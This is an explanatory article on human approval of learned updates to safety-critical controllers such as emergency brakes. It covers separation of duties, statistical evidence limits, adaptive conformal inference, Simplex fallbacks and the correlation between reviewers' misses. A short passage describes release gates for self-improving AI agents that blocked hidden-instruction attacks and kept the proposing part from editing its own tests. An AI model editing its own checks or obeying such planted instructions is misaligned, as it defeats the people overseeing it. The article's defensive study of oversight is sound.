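# Human approval of learned updates to safety-critical controllers, and the separation of proposers from approvers

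## What is being approved, and by whom

A safety-critical controller is a system that acts automatically to prevent or limit harm, and that can injure people if it acts wrongly or fails to act. Examples include a car's automatic emergency brake, a chemical plant's shutdown system, and an insulin pump that stops delivery when blood sugar falls. The controller's calibration is the set of adjustable values that determine when and how strongly it acts, such as thresholds and gains (a gain sets the size of the response to a given input). Engineers have long chosen these values by hand, but they can also let an algorithm estimate them from the records of machines in service and repeat the estimate whenever new records arrive.

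Many organisations require a named person or body to approve a learned update before it takes effect. They assign this step, known as an approval gate, to somebody outside the team that produced the update. The practice borrows from bookkeeping, where a second signature guarded against theft as well as mistakes.

### What a threshold does

Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, describe an emergency brake in enough detail to follow step by step. The program predicts where each pedestrian may be in the next moments. It then computes a collision probability, which is the fraction of those predicted positions that overlap the predicted positions of the car. If the fraction exceeds 0.5, the program compares the time the car needs for braking (TTB) with the time left before the collision (TTC):

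risk = min(TTB / TTC, 1)

The brake fires when this risk exceeds 0.99, which means almost no time remains. The numbers 0.5 and 0.99 are part of the calibration, and changing either changes which situations end in full braking.

Other brakes have further conditions. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) ran simulations based on crashes from the German GIDAS database. The simulated brake stayed off as long as the driver could still steer clear, and it could fire only within a set time before impact. When such a condition delayed braking until it was too late to prevent the crash, the paper treated the condition as the likely cause. A setting can therefore cause harm even when the sensors and code work as designed.

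Setting a braking threshold involves a tradeoff between missed collisions and needless braking. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), the report of an entry to a simulated driving contest, an early configuration triggered braking at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also triggered braking in 29 of 46 sampled drives without a collision, mostly because of cars parked along the kerb. When traffic crossed its path, the brake simulated in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) gave a false alarm in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.12%), but it failed to fire in 24.20% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. These are different systems in different simulations, so the figures do not show the effect of changing a single system's threshold, but in each case a low rate of one error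 came with a much higher rate of the other.

Emergency braking is abrupt, and a car behind may run into the one that brakes. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), which argues for gentler preventive braking, manufacturers therefore tune emergency brakes for an extremely low rate of false activations and accept more missed ones.

### By hand, offline or in service

An engineer who sets a threshold by hand relies on experience and track tests, and can usually explain the choice. In a learned calibration, an algorithm estimates the value from data. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (2014) describes an early, simple case, for a warning rather than a brake. The researchers took the distribution of drivers' reaction times, fixed the acceptable probability of an accident at 1%, and calculated when the warning had to sound. They then compared a threshold for the whole population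 with thresholds fitted to individual drivers. The population threshold produced more false alarms and spread them unevenly across drivers. Fitting thresholds to individuals did not remove the trade-off between false alarms and accidents, so somebody still had to choose the acceptable probability of an accident.

Learning of this kind usually happens offline, on data engineers have already collected. They can freeze the result, give it a version number, and test it against the version it would replace. In online learning, the controller changes while it is in service, without a separate release. Two cars that left the factory with the same threshold may have different ones a month later, and there is no finished version to examine. An approver can still judge in advance the learning rule and the limits within which it may move the threshold, but not each resulting value.

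A pre-authorised change plan falls between these. It specifies which later changes may be made and what tests they must pass. A human still approves the plan in advance, but that approval covers a range of future values.

### One update, from data to rollback

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's emergency brake activates when the estimated collision probability exceeds 0.70. Drivers complain that it brakes unnecessarily. A learning system given fleet data on unnecessary braking proposes raising the threshold to 0.80.

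The new version no longer brakes when the estimate peaks between 0.70 and 0.80. When the estimate climbs past 0.80, the new version still brakes, but later than the old one. If the climb from 0.70 to 0.80 takes a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres before the brake command.

The fleet-data team starts the process. Cars in the fleet record and upload the seconds around each activation, and the team's analysts label each braking as necessary or unnecessary. They have to label carefully because a recording of a pedestrian who stepped back just in time looks much like a false alarm, and no recording shows what would have happened without the braking.

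Learning engineers then fit the threshold to the labelled data. They choose what the algorithm should minimise and how heavily to weigh a missed collision against a needless stop, so the resulting threshold of 0.80 reflects a good deal of human judgement. These engineers are the proposer, the team that produces the update and asks for its release.

Test engineers run the old and new versions through replayed recordings, simulation and track trials. They belong to the proposing team in some companies but not in others. Their choice of scenarios can determine the result. Schratter and colleagues noticed that every pedestrian scenario in the test protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, leads to a collision unless the car reacts. A brake that is too cautious could pass such a test, so they added three scenarios in which the right response was not to brake hard. The proposal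 to move to 0.80 carries the opposite risk, because a brake that never fires would score perfectly on a test set made up of drivers' complaints about needless braking.

The proposer next assembles the evidence package, which contains the test results, a description of the data, and a risk analysis. For the invented brake, the proposer should state which roads, speeds and weather the recordings cover, how the analysts labelled them, and which collisions the car avoids at 0.70 but not at 0.80.

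The package goes to the gate owner, the team or body that sets the release conditions and decides whether an update meets them. A condition that the gate owner sets before the evaluation is an acceptance criterion. For example, the manufacturer might require a certain reduction in unnecessary braking, and also that the new version avoid every track-test collision that the old one avoids. What the criteria leave out matters a great deal. In the contest behind *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, a car hit from behind did not lose its whole score for the scene, so the scoring rewarded conservative braking. *Vision Zero* calls false activations dangerous because they can cause such rear-end crashes. Even an honest reviewer who used the contest's scoring as a release condition would approve a brake that fires too often.

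The gate owner can approve the update, refuse it, ask for more evidence, or approve it only for some cars or conditions. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published its procedure for release decisions. Two measures describe how well a gate works. Its catch rate is the share of unsafe updates that it stops. A wrongful hold occurs when it stops a safe update, which delays the release and can prolong a risk on the road. If 0.80 is the better setting, for example, every week at 0.70 brings needless emergency stops with traffic behind.

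After approval, release engineers start a phased release. They send the new threshold to a small part of the fleet first, perhaps one car in a hundred, and keep the option of returning to the old version. Field-safety analysts monitor the release by comparing activations, complaints and crashes in the updated cars with those in the rest. If the updated cars appear to do worse, somebody has to order the rollback to 0.70. The manufacturer should name that person beforehand and let them act without a meeting, because the old version has already been approved and the new one stays on the road while people deliberate.

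### Where separation of duties comes from

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody can both make a change and approve it. In the example, it bars the learning engineers from signing the release of 0.80. The rule grew out of what accountants call internal check. OpenTuition's teaching notes *Internal control, fraud* describe it as an arrangement in which another person or a later stage of the process independently checks one person's work.

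From early on, internal control was meant to guard against both dishonesty and error. Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, traces the professional definitions back to 1936, when the American Institute of Accountants described "internal check and control" as a company's own measures to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its book-keeping. A 1951 speech from the SEC, the United States' securities regulator, described internal check as a feature of the accounting system itself, internal auditing as a supplementary activity, and internal control as the broad plan that contains both. An approval gate resembles internal check because work must pass through it before going ahead, whereas an audit usually comes afterwards.

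Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles and credited the observation behind it to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons systems that fire only when two people give the command.

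David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney brought the bookkeepers' version into computing in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military security had concentrated on keeping secrets, but they argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the records improperly. In their model, users may change protected data only through certified procedures, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. This is closer to a release gate than the two keys are, because certification covers a procedure that other people will run many times. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting on the paper in October 1987.

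Nash and Poland later objected that practice was more varied than Clark and Wilson's model. They described a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions and enforced separation of duties, but met neither the model's rules nor the American government's criteria for trusted computers. They also gave an example of dynamic separation, in which a person's permissions depend on what that person has already done. Under this rule, an engineer who fitted one calibration may review a colleague's, but never their own. Small teams find this convenient, but it also allows two engineers to approve each other's work leniently for years while complying with the rule.

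The rule separating duties is now standardised as AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from NIST, the American standards agency. STIG Viewer's online copy, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organisation to document the duties it separates and to define access rights that support the separation. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider those systems together. For example, the manufacturer might lock the approval button in its release tool but still let the learning engineers write 0.80 directly into the file that the cars download.

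### Fraud and error need different reviewers

AC-5 concerns the abuse of authorised privileges, and its stated aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". The reviewer serves that aim mainly by being someone other than the proposer. The reviewer must be identifiable, must not gain from the abuse, and must see records that the proposer cannot alter. If a learning engineer deletes the failed test runs before submitting the package, a reviewer with access to the original test log can find the gap without knowing much about braking.

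Catching an honest mistake requires more of a reviewer. Suppose instead that the analysts labelled a hundred brakings as unnecessary because the pedestrian stepped back in time in each case. The log is complete and nobody has lied. To find the mistake, a reviewer must doubt the labels, know how pedestrians behave, and have time to watch the recordings. A reviewer who works from the same labels and simulator will probably make the same honest mistake.

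This reviewer needs independence, which is the degree to which a reviewer is free of the proposer's management, incentives, data and assumptions. Separation of duties ensures only that the proposer and the approver are different people. They may still report to the same manager, whose bonus depends on reducing complaints about braking. Accountants have encountered this weakness too. Hay reports that in 1987 an American commission on fraudulent financial reporting found that some frauds involved transactions that management controlled directly, outside the system of internal accounting controls. It is harder to find a reviewer who doesn't share the proposer's assumptions than one who reports to a different manager, because the people who know most about a brake have often learned about it from the same data and colleagues.

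### Approving an update and approving an action

Approving an update before release differs from approving a single action while the system runs. The two commanders of a nuclear weapon approve a single action, as does the official who reviews a document before it leaves a classified network. NIST has a separate control for this kind of document review, for use where fully automated decisions are not possible. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general mechanism a "prescript", a rule that a user must follow before gaining access, which lets a person judge whether the access is needed.

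An emergency brake leaves no time for a person to approve each activation. Schratter and colleagues assumed a delay of 200 milliseconds for tracking an object and another 200 for the brake to respond. At 50 km/h a car covers about 5.6 metres in that time, before anybody could read a request for approval. A person therefore has to judge the threshold earlier, while it is still a proposal. The approver then has days to decide and can ask for another test. But a single approval of the 0.80 threshold applies to every later activation in every car that receives it, including activations in situations that nobody tested.

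## Why learned adjustments are held for approval

The learning engineers can show that 0.80 fits their recordings better than 0.70, but they cannot show from those recordings that 0.80 is safe. The quantity the algorithm minimises may omit part of the harm, and traffic may have changed since the recordings were made. Serious misses are too rare to measure, and when the brake intervenes, the engineers cannot observe what would have happened without it. A threshold set by hand has the same weaknesses, but they are more pressing with learning because an algorithm can produce a new value every week, each with a good score.

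### Harm that the objective omits

Suppose the learning engineers set the algorithm to minimise the number of needless stops plus twenty times the number of missed collisions. That sum counts a collision at 15 km/h the same as one at 60 km/h. The algorithm may therefore select a higher threshold that removes many needless stops in town but adds a few missed collisions on fast roads, where they are most likely to kill.

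Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, trained landing controllers in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward penalised crashes and unstable manoeuvres, yet some landings that earned a high reward still broke a touchdown limit. Reward generally rose during training, but the share of safe landings fell from 94.1% after 7 million training steps to 87.2% after 8 million. An engineer who picked the release version by reward could have picked the less safe one, because a test that scores an update by its training objective misses whatever that objective leaves out.

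### Conditions that change

A controller's miss rate depends on the conditions it meets. Suppose the brake misses 0.1% of avoidable collisions on dry roads and 2% in snow. If snow accounts for 2% of the events in the recordings, the overall miss rate is about 0.14%. In a winter when snow accounts for 30%, the rate rises to 0.67% even though the threshold hasn't changed. Jiang and Yang likewise define the reliability of their landing controllers as an average over a stated distribution of disturbances and starting conditions, and they warn that approval under one distribution does not carry over to another.

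The change can also come from inside the car. The number 0.80 is an estimated collision probability, so an update to the software that predicts pedestrians' movements can alter what it means. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) call fixed thresholds unreliable because they expect learned safety estimates to err more in situations that the training data represent poorly. They let the threshold adjust automatically instead.

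### Misses too rare to measure

Suppose the records contain 600 relevant events, meaning events in which the car would have hit somebody unless the brake acted, and the brake missed none of them. If the true miss rate is p and the events are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^600. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/600 = 0.5%

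The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A brake that misses one collision in 250 would still have no misses in 600 events about 9% of the time.

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3/0.001, or 3,000, events without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700. If the average car meets one relevant event in ten years, 3,000 events take 30,000 car-years of driving. Even that many events provide little evidence about unusual cases. If one event in 50 involves a child at dusk, only 60 of the 3,000 do, and the upper bound on the miss rate for those 60 is 5%.

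These counts also apply only to the setting that produced them, so six hundred clean events at 0.70 support a claim about 0.70 but not about 0.80. The manufacturer can collect field events at 0.80 only by using that setting on the road, which is one reason for a phased release.

Repeated proposals weaken the evidence further. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a gate that checks a controller's proposed actions one at a time and has a 5% chance of admitting an unsafe one. If the controller may try again after each refusal, and the checks are independent, the chance of admitting at least one unsafe action after k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The same arithmetic applies to a team that submits a new threshold every week until one passes, provided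 each test uses new data. If the team reuses one test set, the results are no longer independent, but the team may gradually fit its proposals to that set.

### Outcomes that the logs hide

The old brake fires above 0.70, so the logs contain no example of what happens between 0.70 and 0.80 without braking.

The logs also don't show which events those are, because braking slows the car and lowers the estimate. When the estimate peaks at 0.74 in a recording, the pedestrian may have been about to step back, or the estimate may have been one that would have reached 0.95 without braking. The new version would not brake in the first case and would brake late in the second. More recordings like these do not help, because the car brakes in all of them.

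A proposal to lower the threshold to 0.60 has a different gap in its evidence. Events that peaked between 0.60 and 0.70 did not trigger automatic braking, so engineers can count the collisions among them, but not the rear-end crashes that the additional braking would cause.

The manufacturer could fill the first gap by disabling the brake at random in that range, but this would expose pedestrians to the risk it wanted to measure. Simulations and track trials with dummies avoid this, but their results depend on how the simulated pedestrian or dummy moves, which an engineer has to decide.

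### The case for automatic updating

All four problems also affect the approved threshold of 0.70. Holding 0.80 for approval keeps 0.70 on the road, though it too was imperfectly tested and may have been fitted to traffic that no longer exists. An algorithm that corrects itself after each error could respond the same day. Self-adjusting controllers are older than modern machine learning. The X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967 had a flight controller that adjusted its own gains.

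The best-developed statistical version is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced. It works on top of any forecasting program. Instead of a single forecast, the method issues a range of values and aims for the true outcome to fall outside that range only a fixed share of the time, α. For a brake, the range might cover the places where a pedestrian could be one second from now. After each outcome the method updates its working error level, α_t:

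α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ sets the step size. A lower α_t gives a wider range. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Gibbs and Candès proved that after T outcomes the observed error rate differs from α by at most

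(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof requires no assumption about how the data arise. If α_t falls below zero, the method issues a range that contains every possible value, so the next outcome cannot be a miss and α_t rises. Similarly, α_t cannot go far above one. Because α_t equals its starting value plus γ times the accumulated gap between the target and the misses, limiting α_t also limits that gap. With the values above, the bound is 181/T, so guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,100 outcomes.

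Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. A fixed version failed to cover the swings of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% coverage target. They displayed results for four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive version performed well on all twelve.

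Huriot and colleagues applied the method to a controller. Their program lets a vehicle pursue its task until a learned estimate of safety falls below a threshold, then switches to a learned safe policy. After each step, it compares the predicted safety with a revised value based on the next observation, and raises the threshold if its predictions were too optimistic. In two simulated navigation tasks, this automatic adjustment led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data.

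### Why a good average is not enough

The guarantee applies to the sequence of outcomes as a whole, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee. With a 1% failure target, a brake may fail for 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and all 100 may be children at dusk. A forecaster could also meet a 90% coverage target by naming the whole road nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. The proof requires that the forecaster be able to name every possible value, which for a brake would mean stopping for everything.

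Tighter control of the average error rate can even worsen coverage at individual moments. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied rules that force the observed error rate to approach its target at the speed T^(−β). They showed that when β is at most 1/2, the accumulated error in moment-by-moment coverage need not grow faster than √T, the rate an ordinary method achieves on stable data. Above 1/2, it must grow in proportion to T^β. This is because error counts vary by chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with a 10% error rate will typically miss its expected count by about 30 in 10,000 trials. A rule that allows less variation must sometimes widen or narrow the range to correct the count, whatever the situation on the road. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step satisfies the strictest of these constraints, β = 1, and its threshold keeps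 moving even when conditions are stable.

The update also requires err_t. A program that predicts where a pedestrian will be can check its prediction a second later, but one that adjusts the braking threshold needs a record of whether braking was necessary, which the logs do not show once the car has braked. Existing methods typically assume that the true outcome becomes visible at every step, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, relaxed this assumption and kept the long-run guarantee when feedback arrives only some of the time. But *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), which compares such methods, describes intermittent feedback as arriving with a positive probability, and between 0.70 and 0.80 that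 probability is zero.

Huriot and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They call their guarantee "soft" because it caps the long-run share of violations but permits single ones, and they do not certify the policy that takes over. The learned safety estimate also determines what counts as a violation, so if it wrongly treats a dangerous state as safe both before and after a step, the comparison registers no error.

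Two other papers from 2026 address parts of the problem. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* starts from the observation that the standard method limits how often errors occur, which is insufficient when their cost also matters. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* extends earlier guarantees from one step ahead to several and derives long-run safety for the controlled system. The safety result is asymptotic, meaning it applies as operating time grows without limit, so the first month after an update needs separate evidence.

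### Learning inside fixed limits

Engineers can also let the learned part change freely while a simpler controller is ready to take over. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, credits this design, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 publication by Sha. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers safely while they run.

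The design has three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody needs to trust, normally runs the machine. A safe controller can perform a few simple manoeuvres, such as stopping. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the safe controller when danger approaches. The switching boundary is based on the safe controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to return the machine to equilibrium. If the monitor switches after the machine has left that region, the safe controller may be unable to recover it.

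Nesti and colleagues built the design for an inverted pendulum and a small rover, each with a learned controller. They calculated the region of attraction for the pendulum. The rover's surroundings were too complex for that calculation, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles. In both experiments, the fallback prevented faults that the learned component would otherwise have caused. They caution that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

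Keeping a learned controller safe limits its performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the learned controller gets only as much freedom as the certified region allows. They enlarged that freedom by choosing among several safe controllers during operation, and their system stayed safe when they injected faults into it. The learned controller itself remains unverified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design's purpose as constraining what that controller may do.

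Wan and colleagues worked out when such a guarantee still holds after the learned controller is replaced. The monitor must certify a set of actions as safe before it receives the learned controller's choice, and the learned controller must have no other route to the machine's actuators. The fallback also needs its own safety argument, made at design time. The probability of a violation then stays below the sum of the monitor's error probabilities and the remaining risk in the design-time argument, whatever the learned controller does. The system's owners can therefore retrain the learned controller every night without repeating the safety argument.

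This scheme is hard to apply to an emergency brake, which is usually itself the monitor and fallback for the driver or an automated driving program. Moving its threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 changes the part that the theorem requires to be sound. Hard braking is also not a safe default when a lorry is following closely. The manufacturer could still confine automatic changes to a narrow band, say 0.68 to 0.72, and keep a separate fixed rule that brakes when almost no time remains. A person would have to approve the band and the fixed rule, as with a pre-authorised change plan.

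A second theorem by Wan and colleagues sets a limit on what any monitor with imperfect sensors can achieve. Suppose two situations require different decisions but produce identical sensor readings, as when one pedestrian is about to stop at the kerb and another is about to step out. If the monitor may make an unsafe decision at most 1% of the time in one situation, it can make that same decision at most 1% of the time in the other, where it would be safe and useful. Better statistics cannot remove this conflict, so either the engineers need a sensor that distinguishes the two pedestrians or somebody has to decide which error to accept.

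### A statistical rule for approval

Even when an update must pass a check before use, a program can apply the acceptance criterion. Jiang and Yang designed such a rule for their landing controllers, requiring a safe-landing probability of at least 0.95. A simulated landing counted as safe only if it met limits on position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch angle, and both landing legs made contact.

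The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After S safe and F unsafe landings, the updated distribution of p is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). The program then uses this distribution to calculate q, the probability that p is at least 0.95. It approves the controller when q reaches 0.95, rejects it when q falls to 0.05, and otherwise runs another landing. It makes no decision before 30 landings and stops at 100.

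The rule was applied to ten versions of a controller trained with an algorithm called PPO, saved after every million training steps, and to two trained with another algorithm called SAC. It rejected nine of the twelve, all within 32 landings, approved one, and left two undecided after 100 landings.

| Controller | Safe landings | q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 7 million steps | 94.1% | 0.2415 | Undecided at 100 |
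| PPO, 10 million steps | 95.7% | 0.5729 | Undecided at 100 |
| SAC, 1 million steps | 88.0% | 0.0016 | Rejected at 30 |
| SAC, 2 million steps | 99.0% | 0.9645 | Approved at 74 |

Without the rule, the controller in the second row would have been approved simply because its 95.7% exceeded the required 95%, although the evidence was little better than a coin toss.

The reported approval at the 74th landing does not fit the rule. q first reaches 0.95 at the 58th landing if no landing is unsafe, and at the 92nd if one is. The reported q of 0.9645 corresponds to 99 safe landings in 100, so the update would still be approved under the rule, but later.

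Jiang and Yang did not measure how often the rule approves a bad controller when the procedure is repeated. By a rough calculation from their stated settings, a controller whose true probability is just under 0.95 would be approved about 8% of the time, after either 58 clean landings or 92 with a single early failure. If a team submitted ten such controllers and tested each on fresh landings, at least one would more likely than not be approved. A gate owner who uses a rule like this should therefore count the attempts.

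The required 95% success rate is also far below what a brake needs, since it allows one failure in twenty. Requiring 99.9% under the same rule would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, as calculated earlier. The landings were also in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, so q measures confidence only about results in that simulation.

### Gates written before the change

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, automated more of the approval process. The system runs AI agents, so it resembles a brake only in that it revises its own thresholds and can act on the world. Each new capability must pass a suite of tests that predates it, and every change triggers the whole suite again. The part that proposes changes cannot edit the tests.

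The central claim is that no action takes place without a single-use permission from a control module. Soni checked this in a small model of the software by enumerating all 291 reachable states, and found no violation. He also built deliberately faulty versions of the model to confirm that the checker could detect violations, and it caught each one. In a separate test, the software blocked all 432 attacks that tried to trigger forbidden actions through hidden instructions. Over six further releases, the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, and the original safety rules held unchanged.

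Under Soni's rule for thresholds, a change that makes the policy stricter may take effect automatically once it passes the tests, but a change that loosens it always needs a human decision. In the demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval. The rule assumes that making the policy stricter is safe. An extra notification does little harm, but an extra emergency stop can cause a crash, so a lower braking threshold should not take effect automatically.

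Soni states that the formal result covers only the logic that coordinates decisions and permissions in a small model. It excludes the learned components, including the function that produces the risk score. The check can therefore establish that the software obeys the score, but not that the score is correct. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from his own test suite. He planned an outside challenge to the system but had not completed it.

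### What a person can and cannot add

In all these schemes, people chose what the program would check. Jiang and Yang chose 95% and a particular range of disturbances. Soni chose which properties to check and which direction counts as stricter. A human approver is most useful in examining such choices. For the brake, the approver can ask why the objective gives equal weight to collisions at different speeds, whether the recordings include snow, and how many earlier proposals failed before this one passed. The approver can also notice that nobody has tested the events between 0.70 and 0.80, and withhold approval until the test engineers run those cases on a track. An automatic suite will examine such issues only if somebody has already written checks for them.

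A person may also know things that the evidence package lacks, such as how a similar brake behaved on another car, or that the manufacturer is about to sell the model in a colder country. But with 600 clean events instead of 3,000, the upper bound remains 0.5% however experienced the approver is, and approval doesn't establish what a pedestrian would have done if the car had not braked. When neither the tests nor the approver's knowledge can settle such a point, the approver can still refuse the update or restrict it to a few cars, and can state the unresolved risk in the approval.

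## How much a second, independent check can add

An approver prevents harm only by noticing that something is wrong with an update. Nobody knows in advance how often an approver will do this, but a small model with invented numbers shows what the benefit of approval depends on and how it changes when the manufacturer adds another approver.

### One reviewer

Suppose the learning engineers submit 100 updates to the brake over several years, and 5 of them are unsafe. The reviewer catches 60% of the unsafe updates and wrongly holds 5% of the safe ones. On average, the reviewer stops 3 unsafe updates and approves the other 2, along with 90.25 of the 95 safe ones, for a total of 92.25 approvals.

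The review reduced the number of unsafe updates on the road from 5 to 2, although somebody who saw only that approval rate might suspect the reviewer of approving everything. A reviewer who held 7.75 proposals at random would have the same approval rate but let 4.6 unsafe updates through. The approval rate of a financial firm's model reviewers is just as uninformative unless somebody also establishes which models were faulty.

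The proposing team may think poorly of the gate even when it is useful. Of the 7.75 updates the reviewer holds, 4.75 are safe, so the engineers are right in most of their disputes with the reviewer.

### Adding another reviewer

Now suppose two reviewers must both approve each update. An unsafe update passes only if both miss it. If each misses with probability m, the probability of a double miss is

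m² + r·m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when their misses are independent and 1 when they always miss the same updates. The first term is the probability that both would miss an update if their misses were independent, and the second is the probability that correlation adds.

With m = 0.4 and r = 0, both reviewers miss 16% of unsafe updates, so 0.8 of the 5 pass. With r = 0.5, they both miss 28%, and 1.4 pass. With r = 1, 2 pass, the same as with one reviewer. Once one reviewer has missed an unsafe update, the other misses it with probability m + r(1 − m), which is 0.7 when r = 0.5. In that case, a reviewer who catches 60% of all unsafe updates catches only 30% of those the other reviewer missed.

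The two reviewers may also work less carefully because each relies on the other, an effect that experimenters have measured in paired checkers. If each catches only 30% of unsafe updates, 2.45 unsafe updates pass even when their misses are independent (r = 0), which is worse than with one careful reviewer. Two reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer when their individual catch rates fall below about 37% with independent misses, or about 47% with r = 0.5.

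A second reviewer also holds up more safe updates. If the two reviewers make these mistakes independently, together they hold up 9.3 of the 95 safe updates, compared with 4.75 for one reviewer.

### Why reviewers miss the same things

Reviewers who work from the same labels and simulator tend to make the same mistakes. Shared training has a similar effect but is harder to spot. Two engineers who learned about braking from the same colleagues may both forget to consider a lorry following closely, even if they work separately and use different data.

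A summary written by the proposer can have the same effect. Suppose that for one unsafe update in five, the summary leaves out the fact that makes it unsafe, such as the lack of tests between 0.70 and 0.80. Everybody who reads only the summary misses that update. If each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the other unsafe updates, each still misses 40% overall:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

Suppose there are five unsafe updates and two reviewers who don't read the original test log. Both always miss the same one, and each has an independent 25% chance of missing each of the other four. On average, both reviewers miss 25% of the unsafe updates (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25²), so 1.25 pass. The correlation between their misses is r = 0.375. A third reviewer of the same kind lowers the average to 1.06, but adding more can't lower it below 1, because they would all miss the same update. A single reviewer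 who reads the original test log might catch it.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers have studied a similar problem. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the machine acts on the majority result. The expected gain depends on the assumption that programs written independently will also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They studied programs rather than reviewers, but their experiment is relevant to the approval gate because it tested whether people who work separately make the same mistakes.

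Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to determine from radar points whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and gave each student fifteen worked examples. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 output values with those of a reference program.

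The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

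In one pair with strong overlap, a Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at their observed rates, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average. The correlation between their failures works out to 0.59.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people fail at the same places. Their most experienced real-time programmer also made several faults that appeared in other people's programs.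 Two reviewers may likewise miss the same subtle defect even if they share no data and never speak to each other.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem small, and 200 acceptance tests too few. In a UCLA experiment with stricter rules, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

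In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults could not settle the question, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no test of whether its programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Its 64-page specification also prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent.

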